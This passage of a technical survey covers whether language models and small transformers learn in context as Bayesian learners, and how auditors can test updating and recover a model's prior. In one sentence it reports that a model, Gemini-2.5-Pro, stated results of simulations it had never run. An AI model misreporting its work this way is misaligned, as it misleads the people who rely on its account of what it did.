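weight on task i ∝ exp(−(1/(2σ²)) × Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)²)

estimate of w = Σ_i (weight on task i) × w_i

where σ² is the noise variance. The weight is the posterior probability of the task, by Bayes' rule with Gaussian noise, and the estimate is the posterior mean. The other estimator is ridge regression, whose prior is the Gaussian from which the training tasks came. Its estimate is

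estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, the centre of the Gaussian. Neither the training tasks nor their number M appears in the formula.

A one-dimensional case shows how dMMSE and ridge differ. Suppose the training tasks are w = −1 and w = 1, the true task is w = 0.3, and a prompt contains the example x = 1, y = 0.3. dMMSE puts 92 per cent of its weight on w = 1 and estimates 0.83. Ridge estimates 0.24. After ten such examples, ridge estimates 0.29, while dMMSE puts almost all its weight on w = 1. The extra examples move dMMSE further from the true task because it can put weight only on the training tasks.

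dMMSE has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so a perfectly trained network would match it for every M. With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the transformer did. It was near-optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it drifted away from dMMSE and towards ridge, did much better than dMMSE on new tasks, and accepted a somewhat higher training loss than it could have had.

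The drift is gradual, so the team looked for a sharper boundary by giving the network more sequences from the same M tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the network specialise in those tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. This boundary, called the task-diversity threshold, stayed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks whether the extra data came from larger batches or longer training.

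At a diversity of 32,768 training tasks, dMMSE is still clearly worse than ridge on new tasks, so the tasks do not cover the space well enough for the two estimators to coincide. Raventós and colleagues also tried a blurred dMMSE, which models a network that stores its tasks imprecisely by turning each training task into a small Gaussian cloud with the width that works best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it. When they raised the dimension from 8 to 16 and 32, the threshold only rose from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. When they drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, the network learned the estimator that is optimal for the Laplace distribution, so the Gaussian is not a default that transformers fall back on.

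### A prior broader than the training tasks

Above the threshold, the prior an auditor would recover is broader than the training task distribution, because it gives weight to an unlimited number of tasks that never appeared in training. This doesn't contradict the derivation from log loss, because these networks do not reach the minimum of that loss. But it does mean that a task's absence from the training data is not evidence that the model will fail to infer it from a prompt. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise reports that, for tasks confined to low-dimensional subspaces, diverse training lets models generalise to regions where the training distribution has zero density.

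Raventós and colleagues call the high-diversity regime "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the Bayesian estimator for its training tasks. The label can mislead an auditor, because ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a Gaussian prior. A network that matches ridge therefore does have a prior, but it differs from the one its designers put into the data.

An auditor can find out which prior a practice model has by prompting it with tasks that lie between training tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested vectors along paths from one training task to another. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network matched dMMSE along the whole path and did badly in the middle. With 2¹⁰, it beat dMMSE in the middle but fell short of ridge, and with 2¹⁵ it was as good as ridge everywhere. An auditor who tested only the training tasks would see much less of this difference.

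### Why a network would settle for the worse predictor

A network that generalises has a higher training loss than one that specialises. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why a network would still generalise. They studied linear regression, a classification problem, and predicting the next draw from an urn filled with balls of several types. For each task, they compared the network with a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution from which those tasks came. In regression, these predictors are dMMSE and ridge, respectively. The memorising predictor remembers the list of training tasks but still has to work out from the prompt which one it faces.

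Their model treats training itself as a slow Bayesian choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss of generaliser − loss of memoriser) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data that each needs. The memoriser has to store every task, so K_M grows with the length of the list, but K_G does not. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler generaliser. As N grows, the difference in loss counts for more, which increasingly favours the memoriser. A longer list delays this shift because it makes the memoriser more complex and reduces its advantage in loss.

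The team fitted the three free constants, α, β and γ, to the network's predictions, using some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs at a time. The resulting formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including at combinations of list length and training time that were left out of the fit. In linear regression it explained 97 per cent of the variance in the predictions on average. The comparison uses sequences from training tasks, so it is weaker evidence about prompts with new tasks. The complexity measure also failed in three of the classification conditions, where the team multiplied the generaliser's code size by five to make the formula fit.

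The formula also raises a problem for audits, because a network halfway between memorising and generalising may not update like a learner with any single prior. The formula mixes the two predictors' forecasts with weights that depend on the training so far but stay fixed throughout a prompt. A Bayesian learner unsure whether the current task was on the list would shift these weights as it saw more examples.

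### Generalisation that comes and goes

If the balance shifts during training, so does the prior, and a network can learn to handle new tasks and later lose that ability. Researchers call this transient generalisation. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked it in a regression set-up close to the original one. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the network's error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge and then climbed to that of dMMSE. An auditor would have found a broad prior in mid-training and a narrow one at the end, although the training data had not changed. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that a strategy that looks stable now may change later in training.

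Carroll and colleagues found the change of regime at far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues did. All three networks in the table learned regression in 8 dimensions from 16 examples.

| Network | Noise variance | Number of tasks at which the regime changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | 0.25 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers | 0.25 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
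| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | 0.125 | 128 to 362 |

Part of the gap comes from the use of different criteria. Raventós and colleagues asked in which direction extra data pushes the network, while Carroll and colleagues asked which estimator the finished network resembles. Network size also matters, as the two upper rows show, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowers the threshold further. Because the threshold depends on the whole training set-up, there is no reason to expect one number for transformers in general.

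Researchers still disagree about whether generalisation above the threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for 2 million steps, four times as long as usual, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues object that this work measured only the distance to ridge. In their own runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both estimators at once but approached the memorising one faster, which suggests that they would eventually switch to it. Carroll and colleagues expected a switch on theoretical grounds, did not see one above the threshold, and left the question open.

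Two papers from 2026 narrow the disagreement. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends on the previous one, and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, networks memorise their chains without ever generalising fully. This threshold reflects a race between two circuits, one that copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current state and one that recognises the chain. Between the thresholds, networks generalise temporarily before memorising, and they generalise for longer as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store and retrieve the individual chains, so Gibson, Cui and Reddy expect generalisation to last.

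Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data specialisation takes, without fitting any constants. Their tasks are D topics, each a probability distribution over K symbols, and a document is T independent draws from one topic. The generalising predictor is the rule (count of the symbol + 1) / (symbols so far + K), which for K = 2 is the familiar forecast of the uniform coin learner. To specialise, a learner must estimate D(K − 1) free numbers from N documents, and even an ideal one has an average excess loss per symbol of about

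D(K − 1) / (2NT)

nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). With 512 topics, 32 symbols and documents of 128 symbols this comes to 62/N, so the loss is within 0.01 nats of its floor after some 6,200 documents. The data needed for the generalising rule, by contrast, do not depend on the number of topics. With enough topics, the network therefore finds the general rule first and keeps it until the training symbols far outnumber the parameters of the topics. Transformers followed both predictions. On this account a sufficiently expressive network always specialises in the end, and only a limit on capacity, data or training time can stop it.

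Cagnetta and Christensen's analysis also suggests that an auditor can look for signs of the prior in how quickly excess loss falls within a single prompt. A learner with a prior on D known topics needs on the order of log D symbols to recognise one of them, after which its remaining excess loss shrinks exponentially. A learner with the broad prior has to estimate the topic from scratch, so its excess loss after t symbols falls only as (K − 1)/(2t), where K is the alphabet size. For K = 32, the excess loss is still about 0.12 nats after 128 symbols.

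### Common tasks, rare tasks and the tail of the prior

In most of these experiments, all training tasks were equally frequent, whereas actual training data contain a few very common tasks and many rare ones. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, imitated this by giving three major tasks 90 per cent of the training sequences and dividing the rest among up to thousands of minor ones. With enough minor tasks, a single network both recognised the major tasks from those it had learned, as a Bayesian learner with the training prior would, and estimated new tasks from the statistics of the prompt.

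The two abilities depended on different parts of the network's internal activity. In the experiment with biased dice, removing the directions that encode the major tasks eliminated all of the network's gain from context on those tasks, but only 12 per cent of its gain on new ones. Removing a different, nearly perpendicular set of directions eliminated 4 per cent of the gain on the major tasks and 96 per cent of the gain on new ones. An auditor who measures the prior with common tasks may therefore learn little about what the model does with uncommon ones.

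Yan and colleagues also asked what makes the second mode appear. When they added minor tasks but kept the amount of data per task fixed, it did not appear over the range they could test. Making the network wider only postponed it. They conclude that scarce data per task, not limited capacity, drives the change. This fits Cagnetta and Christensen's formula but is harder to reconcile with the capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues propose for their upper threshold. The order of events also differed, as these networks looked like list-learners early on and generalised later, perhaps because three tasks supplied nearly all of the early signal.

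How fast the prior falls off away from the common tasks matters too. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved a bound on how far an ideal learner's posterior remains from the true task θ* after T observations. Its leading term is proportional to

log(1/π(θ*)) / T

where π is the density of the training task distribution. The bound is the continuous relative of the −log₂ P(θ) cost from the coin example. Suppose a task is a single number and θ* lies ten standard deviations from the centre. Under a Gaussian prior, log₂(1/π(θ*)) is about 73. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about 14. (Student's t has heavy tails, which means that it makes extreme values much less rare.) The learner with the Gaussian prior needs about five times as many examples to bring this term down to the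 same size.

Heavy-tailed training distributions have a drawback, because a finite sample represents them poorly. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on regression tasks drawn from a Gaussian and from Student's t distributions with various tails, all with equal variance, then tested them on tasks shifted away from the centre. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, the Gaussian was best for small shifts and the heavy-tailed distributions for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Two models whose training distributions differ only in shape can therefore make similar predictions on typical tasks and very different ones on unusual tasks, so an audit that samples only typical tasks would miss the difference.

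### What small models say about large ones

These experiments show that a network trained only to predict can acquire a prior broader than its training tasks, can lose it with further training, and can treat common and uncommon tasks differently. They don't establish that large language models do the same, but because it is possible, an auditor can't assume that a result for one checkpoint holds for the next. The experiments also give good grounds for rejecting any auditing method that can't tell dMMSE from ridge in a network with 64 known tasks, since there is no reason to trust it on a model with millions of unknown ones.

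The threshold varied more than a hundredfold among small networks on nearly the same problem, so those values can't be used to tell which side of the threshold a given language model is on. Finding that out would require counting the tasks in the model's training text, as would using Cagnetta and Christensen's formula, but Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort such text into tasks or measure its diversity.

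Text also breaks assumptions that the experiments depend on. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail where training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Their largest model had only 26 million parameters. Yan and colleagues usually found that the network's internal state settles into a compact summary of the task. This did not hold when they hid strings of balanced brackets in random symbols, because the right continuation depended on the whole history of brackets. Natural language has similar long-range dependencies. Finally, most of these studies test only which of two predictors a network resembles more, and a language model could resemble neither.

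Yan and colleagues found some direct evidence in pretrained language models. They tested 12 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 word tasks, such as translating into French or giving the opposite, and on altered versions that applied an unnatural transformation to the question or the answer. As examples of an ordinary task accumulated, the models' internal states moved towards a direction specific to that task. With the altered tasks, the states stayed almost perpendicular to all such directions, as in the small networks. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. The evidence is observational, since the team did not intervene on these models, but an auditor can copy the design without knowing the training data, by pairing each familiar task with a version unlikely to have occurred in training and measuring the two separately.

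## Checking whether a model updates by Bayes' rule

A prior helps to predict a model's behaviour only if the model combines it with evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.7 before any toss. This number helps an auditor predict the model's forecast after three tails if the model updates correctly, but it is no use beyond the first forecast if the model simply bets on a repeat of the last toss. The small practice networks have a known training prior to compare against, but a large language model doesn't, so an auditor has to look for patterns of forecasts that no prior could produce.

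### The martingale property

A Bayesian learner's next forecast must equal its current one on average, weighting each possible outcome by the probability the learner gives it. After three heads, the coin learner with a uniform prior forecasts heads with probability 0.8. Another head would raise the forecast to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6, so the average next forecast is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8.

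A sequence of forecasts that never drifts on average is a martingale. The martingale property requires that, for every n and k,

P(observation n + 1 = z | first n observations) = P(observation n + k = z | first n observations)

To forecast k steps ahead, the model generates the observations in between, and the forecast is averaged over all the sequences it might generate. Generated tosses give no new information about the coin, so they should not change the average forecast. Suppose a learner gives heads a probability of 0.8, then moves to 0.9 after a head and to 0.7 after a tail. Because it generates heads 80% of the time, its average next forecast is 0.86, so its own generated tosses have made it more confident of heads. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

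If a learner assigns a sequence of observations the same probability in every order, its forecasts have the martingale property. A learner without this property therefore cannot be Bayesian about observations whose order carries no information. For coin flips, an auditor who can read the model's probabilities can check the property for a single step with three queries: the original prompt, the prompt plus a head, and the prompt plus a tail.

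### A test with generated sequences

Falck and colleagues designed a test for longer stretches that needs only sampled output:

1. Put n observations in the prompt, in a new random order each time, with an instruction that names the type of distribution and says that the observations are independent.
2. Let the model generate m more observations, one at a time. Repeat this to get J sequences (200 for numbers, 80 for text).
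3. Compare the early and late averages of the generated values.
4. Compare how strongly each generated value is related to the next one and to one further on.
5. Compute the same two statistics for 300 sets of sequences from a reference Bayesian model, and count a language model as deviating if it falls outside the reference's 95 per cent interval.

Where z_i is the i-th generated value, the statistics for steps 3 and 4 are

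T₁ = (2 / Jm) × Σ (z_i − z_(i + m/2))

T₂ = (1 / Jm) × Σ (z_(i+1) − z_(i+k)) × z_i

with sums over all sequences and positions. Both should be close to zero. For Gaussian data, the team also computed T₁ with squared values, which detects drift in the spread. T₂ works because two tosses generated by a Bayesian coin learner are related only through the unknown bias, so the distance between them makes no difference.

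Another check measures uncertainty by how widely the averages of the generated sequences are spread. If m grows in proportion to n, this spread should shrink like 1/√n, so four times as many observations should halve it.

The prompt must present the generated values to the model as more data. GPT-4's interface labelled the model's output as its own, so the team put each generated value back into the user's part of the prompt before asking for the next. They also kept most sequences short, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step will do so in 22 per cent of 25-step sequences but 63 per cent of 100-step sequences.

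With 50 tosses in the prompt, the reference model's prior barely affects the result. Replacing its uniform prior with one weighted heavily towards tails changed the intervals by only about 0.0001. A failure is therefore evidence against Bayesian updating under nearly every reasonable prior. But the test provides little evidence about prompts with two or three examples, where a prior has the most influence, so an auditor should repeat it on prompts that short.

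### Results on older models

The experiments date from 2024 and covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. In the text task, each observation described whether a patient had a symptom and whether they had a disease. The probability of disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it.

| Task | Shown | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 the main exception |
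| The same coins | 50 | 100 | Deviations more frequent |
| Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 1 | 100 | 50 | Every model tested deviated clearly except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in text | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated |

On the coin task, the uncertainty of GPT-3 and Mistral-7B shrank at close to the Bayesian rate. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3.

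They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The agreement on short coin sequences matters just as much to an auditor, because it means a prior may still describe some models well on simple tasks and over short sequences.

### Learners that forget

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used a different method and reached a more favourable conclusion. They read the probability of heads directly from small open models. Across 50 wordings of the question, every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling base models the coin's bias hardly helped, and they kept giving heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Showing tosses in the prompt changed the forecasts much more.

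To study the updating, the team showed models 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin with bias 0.75 and the rest from one with bias 0.25. They then fitted a Bayesian learner with a fading memory. It keeps a running score α for heads and β for tails, forecasts heads with probability α / (α + β), and after each toss computes

α ← γα + (1 if heads), β ← γβ + (1 if tails)

When γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the starting values of α and β are the prior. When γ is below 1, the prior and old tosses gradually count for less.

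The fitted learner matched some models almost perfectly. Its best-fitting values of γ suggest heavy forgetting, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight and attribute most errors to poor priors. The values ran from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Such a learner's memory holds the equivalent of about 1 / (1 − γ) tosses, or between 1.4 and 11. Instruction tuning lowered γ from 0.88 to 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.49 to 0.31 in Gemma, but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral. Forgetting may be rational here, because the coin did change, and a Bayesian learner that thought it might change would also favour recent tosses.

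A forgetful learner can pass most of a martingale test. If S = α + β and the current forecast is p, then α = pS, and the average forecast after one self-generated toss is

(γpS + p) / (γS + 1) = p

There is no drift, so T₁ and T₂ are zero on average. Only the check on uncertainty reveals the fault, because a learner with a fixed memory stops becoming more certain. If it generates tosses for long enough, a run of identical results eventually displaces everything else in its memory, and from then on it generates only heads or only tails. An auditor who sampled a prior from such runs would find only coins that always land the same way.

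### What order sensitivity costs

Forgetting makes forecasts depend on the order of the examples. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction but argue that one should ask how much it costs. If b is the Bayesian forecast, q_order is the model's forecast for one ordering, and q_average is its forecast averaged over orderings, then

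average of KL(b ‖ q_order) = KL(b ‖ q_average) + J

where J is never negative. J is the extra log loss from using one arbitrary order instead of averaging over all of them.

Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.7 and a model gives 0.8 for one order of the tosses and 0.6 for the other. The model's average forecast matches the Bayesian one and J is only 0.036 bits, even though each forecast is off by 0.1.

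After 256 tosses, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B also lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per forecast relative to a Bayesian learner. The team had first mixed in a 1 per cent uniform forecast to avoid probabilities near zero. The match is worse in short prompts. With a four-symbol alphabet, the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over orderings of the symbols, were 0.116 bits from the Bayesian ones after four symbols and 0.005 bits after 256.

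Low log loss shows that a model predicts accurately, but it is weaker evidence about the model's prior. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to odds of 4 and 1.5, so the prior odds inferred from them would differ by a factor of almost three. Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies. In short prompts, the models were much closer to the Bayesian learner than to this predictor, since they reserved some probability for symbols that had not yet appeared. So the models used something like a prior, but the comparison could not reliably distinguish the team's reference prior from a uniform one.

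Much of the order sensitivity comes from positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. Restarting the position count at each example in Qwen2.5-7B cut the variance across orders by a factor of about 21. Small transformers trained without positional encoding showed no order sensitivity.

### A shuffling check

An auditor can measure order sensitivity with a prompt of seven heads and three tails. These have only 120 possible orders, so the auditor can try them all and record the model's probability of heads after each. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior gives 8/12, or 0.67, for every order. The other columns show learners that start from the same prior but forget at the rates fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version.

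| Order of the ten tosses | No forgetting | γ = 0.88 | γ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tails first | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.995 |
| HHTHHTHHTH | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Three tails last | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Average over all orders | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation over all orders | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Replacing one head with a tail moves the ideal forecast from 0.67 to 0.58. If shuffling the tosses changes a model's forecasts by more than that, as it does with γ = 0.47, then order affects the forecasts more than changing one toss should. In that case, the auditor should not infer a prior from any single prompt.

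Averaging over orders removes the scatter, and 20 random orders are enough to fix the average to within about 0.01 when the standard deviation is 0.05. But averaging can't restore a prior that no longer affects the learner's forecasts. With γ = 0.47 the average is 0.70, the share of heads in the prompt, whereas Bayes' rule with the uniform prior would give 0.67. The prior of such a learner can be found only from its first one or two forecasts.

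The check works best with probabilities read directly from the model. With 100 sampled answers per order, chance produces a standard deviation of about 0.047, which would hide the effect in the middle column. The check also applies only where order is irrelevant to the task. In a control task where the first example mattered, Chlon and colleagues found that removing the position information raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

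### Newer models and reasoning

Later repetitions of the martingale test still find drift in some cases. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. In Llama, the average forecast drifted for about five answers and then settled.

Forecasts can settle down without satisfying the martingale property, which also requires later forecasts to match the first. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama chose the right answer 78 per cent of the time when asked once, but only 50 per cent when its answer came from a long run. The instruction to keep answering may account for part of this gap. Starting the run with five independently drawn answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. An auditor who discards the unstable start of a run may therefore be measuring a forecast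 that the procedure created.

Even models trained on known tasks can fail tests of Bayesian updating. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. One model learned to continue records of games played by Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possibility from the posterior and plays the best option under it. On Gaussian problems, the model played about as well as Thompson sampling but failed all but two of the martingale tests. Each test used 5,000 generated sequences, enough for even small deviations to count as failures, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how large the deviations were. A related model that the team designed to be insensitive to order also failed the martingale tests, so removing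 order sensitivity is not enough to make a learner Bayesian.

Other studies compare forecasts directly with the exact answer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 tosses to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts often went too far towards 0 or 1. A moderate prior has almost no influence after so many tosses, so these are probably updating errors. The small models' forecasts also differed visibly depending on whether the tosses arrived one per message or all at once.

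*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models roughly followed Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs during games, but less closely as the interaction went on. It used a measure from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), the correlation between a model's changes of belief and the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. This correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the model's changes, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect score.

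In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein. They gave models a prior over the classes, the probabilities of each experimental result, and up to six results, and asked for the posterior. All five models they tested were far off when they answered without reasoning, that is, without first writing out intermediate steps. With reasoning, recent models such as Gemma-4-31B were almost exact. When the likelihood had no simple formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it matched the Bayesian answer once it could execute code.

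This shows that a reasoning model can apply Bayes' rule to a prior it is given, but not that the model's own habits in a new task follow from a prior, because the testers supplied both the prior and the likelihood. Another of their experiments is more relevant to audits. They asked for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating exceeding various thresholds, and looked for combinations that break the rules of probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of 30 scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Auditors usually put each question in a fresh conversation, so the answers they collect may not fit any single prior.

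Reasoning can also introduce drift of its own. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate how strongly a model believed a claim at the start and at the end of its reasoning. They then fitted

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀

across many questions. If the starting belief does not predict the change, β₁ is zero. In forecasting, contested value questions and reviews of scientific papers, they found that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the reasoning draws on outside evidence, this is not proof of faulty updating. A Bayesian learner whose prior was too cautious would also tend to move towards the extremes as real evidence came in, since the martingale property only concerns data that the learner itself expects.

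### What a failed test implies

An auditor can still recover the prior from a model that gives every example too much or too little weight by the same factor, because the model's log odds still form a straight line whose intercept gives the prior. Suppose the prior odds on a rule are 1 to 4 and each example should multiply them by four, but the model multiplies them only by two. The odds after one, two and three examples are 1/2, 1 and 2, and extending this pattern back to zero examples gives the correct prior odds of 1/4. An auditor who assumed the proper factor of four would get 1/8 from the first forecast and 1/32 from the third.

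Forgetting does more damage because it discounts the prior along with old examples. After five tosses, the starting scores retain 53 per cent of their weight with γ = 0.88 but only 2 per cent with γ = 0.47. The auditor can fit γ and the prior together if the data include the earliest forecasts. Similarly, if a model passes on short generated sequences but drifts on long ones, its prior may be usable over the range of lengths at which it passed, and a report of the prior should state that range.

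In the worst case, there is no prior to recover, because forecasts change with order, wording or message format as much as with evidence, and no consistent rule describes the changes. Before concluding this, the auditor should check whether the model treats order as informative, as a learner would if it expected the coin to change. To test this, the auditor can state in the prompt that a single fixed coin produced all the tosses, then shuffle them again. If the order effect disappears, the model had a prior over a wider set of tasks than the auditor had listed.

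## Sampling the prior from a model's own output

An auditor could ask a model for its prior. *LLM-Prior* (2025) reports the results for a coin. When the prompt described every bias as equally likely, the model returned Beta(1, 1), which is the uniform distribution. When the prompt expressed some confidence that the coin was fair, it returned Beta(5, 5), which peaks at 0.5. (Beta(a, b) is the posterior of a learner that starts from a uniform prior and sees a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails.) A description of a strong bias towards heads produced a distribution peaking at 0.944. These answers translate a description into a formula, so they don't show which prior the model uses for a coin that nobody has described. The prior in a model's answer may also differ from the one its forecasts imply.

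Sampling methods estimate a model's prior without asking the model to state it. The auditor has the model generate data or answer questions, using a procedure that produces random draws from the prior if the model follows Bayes' rule. A histogram of enough draws then approximates the prior. The two main methods are predictive Monte Carlo, which uses long generated sequences, and iterated in-context learning, which uses chains of short questions.

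### Predictive Monte Carlo

A learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias forecasts heads with probability 1/2 on the first toss. If it generates a head, its next forecast rises to 2/3. Later tosses move the forecast less and less, so each sequence settles at a share of heads that depends largely on the early tosses. Over many sequences, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, matching the uniform prior. If the prior instead contains two equally probable coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, half the sequences settle near 0.2 and half near 0.8.

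Predictive Monte Carlo turns this into a procedure:

1. From an empty prompt, let the model generate a long sequence, drawing each observation from its own forecast.
2. Compute the task that the finished sequence implies. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
3. Repeat many times and plot the results.

If the auditor starts from a prompt that contains observations, the histogram shows the posterior instead of the prior. The method comes from Fortini and Petrone's work in Bayesian statistics, and Aswadi and colleagues applied it to transformers trained on known tasks.

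Their first test used a two-layer transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They generated 1,000 sequences of 450 tosses from an empty prompt, and the histogram closely followed the uniform prior. They then gave the network 32 tosses, with 5 ones and 27 zeros. Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into Beta(6, 28), which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.064. The histogram of continued sequences closely followed this distribution too. Together, the results indicate that the network acquired the training prior and updates it correctly.

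Sequences have to be long because chance variation in short ones obscures the prior. Even if a learner's prior puts all its weight on a coin with bias 0.2, the share of heads varies from sequence to sequence, with a standard deviation of 0.019 for 450 tosses and 0.126 for ten. The variation at ten tosses is enough to make nearby tasks indistinguishable.

### Recovering more complex tasks

Aswadi and colleagues also tested three families of tasks in which a task consists of several numbers.

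| Family | What defines a task | How to compute it from a sequence | Sequences used for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns with balls of 12 colours | 12 proportions | Share of each colour | 1,024 of 255 draws |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | Least squares | 3,000 of 56 examples |
| Markov chains with 10 states | 100 transition probabilities | Counts of each transition, plus one | 1,024 of 400 steps |

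Regression required two changes. The network predicts outputs but not inputs, so the team drew each input at random and sampled the output from the network. Earlier regression transformers gave only a single best guess, with no distribution to sample from, so the new network divides the range of outputs into 256 bins and assigns a probability to each.

When training used a short list of tasks (eight urns, eight regression tasks or four Markov chains), the recovered prior matched that list. The recovered posterior was also correct after a short prompt from a task on the list. With longer lists, the posterior moved towards that of a learner with the broader prior, so the task-diversity threshold appears in the recovered beliefs as well as in the forecasts. For urns after prompts of 16 draws, however, the threshold appeared only in the recovered beliefs.

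The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues point out that each task has 90 free parameters and that their network was small. Their estimator may also have loosened the match, because it adds one to every count. In a 400-step sequence from the network, each of the ten states occurs about 40 times. A transition with probability 0.5 therefore occurs about 20 times, and adding one to each of the ten counts gives an estimate of 21/50, or 0.42.

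The most serious mismatch came from regression prompts whose task was not on the training list. The recovered posterior matched neither a learner restricted to the list nor one with the broader prior. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know whether the network's actual posterior differed from both on unfamiliar prompts or its sequences violated the conditions under which the method works. An auditor interested in unusual instructions would often face the same uncertainty.

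### When the histogram is a prior

Predictive Monte Carlo requires the model's forecasts to converge along each generated sequence. Either exchangeability or the martingale property guarantees this. Statisticians have also proved that forecasts with some drift still converge if the drift shrinks quickly enough.

These weaker conditions matter because real networks often fail the stricter ones. TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, fails the martingale test. Yet Aswadi and colleagues cite work in which uncertainty estimates based on its generated sequences remained stable and contained the true value about as often as they should. A check of one of the weaker conditions on TabPFN was inconclusive because it required so many generated sequences.

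Aswadi and colleagues did not check whether their own networks met the conditions. They relied on agreement with a known prior or posterior, which is convincing where one exists. The paper leaves open whether the method works on language models, which have no known prior or posterior to compare against and can drift or forget over long sequences.

Language models also lack a truly empty prompt. The small coin network had learned to forecast the first toss after a special start symbol. A language model needs some text indicating that coin tosses come next, and that text is itself evidence about the coin.

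### Why a chain of answers can reach the prior

Iterated in-context learning comes from research on the evolution of language. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews simulations in which each learner acquires a language from examples produced by the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. Languages that began as random pairings of signals and meanings developed regular structure. One question was whether this structure came from the transmission or from biases built into the learners.

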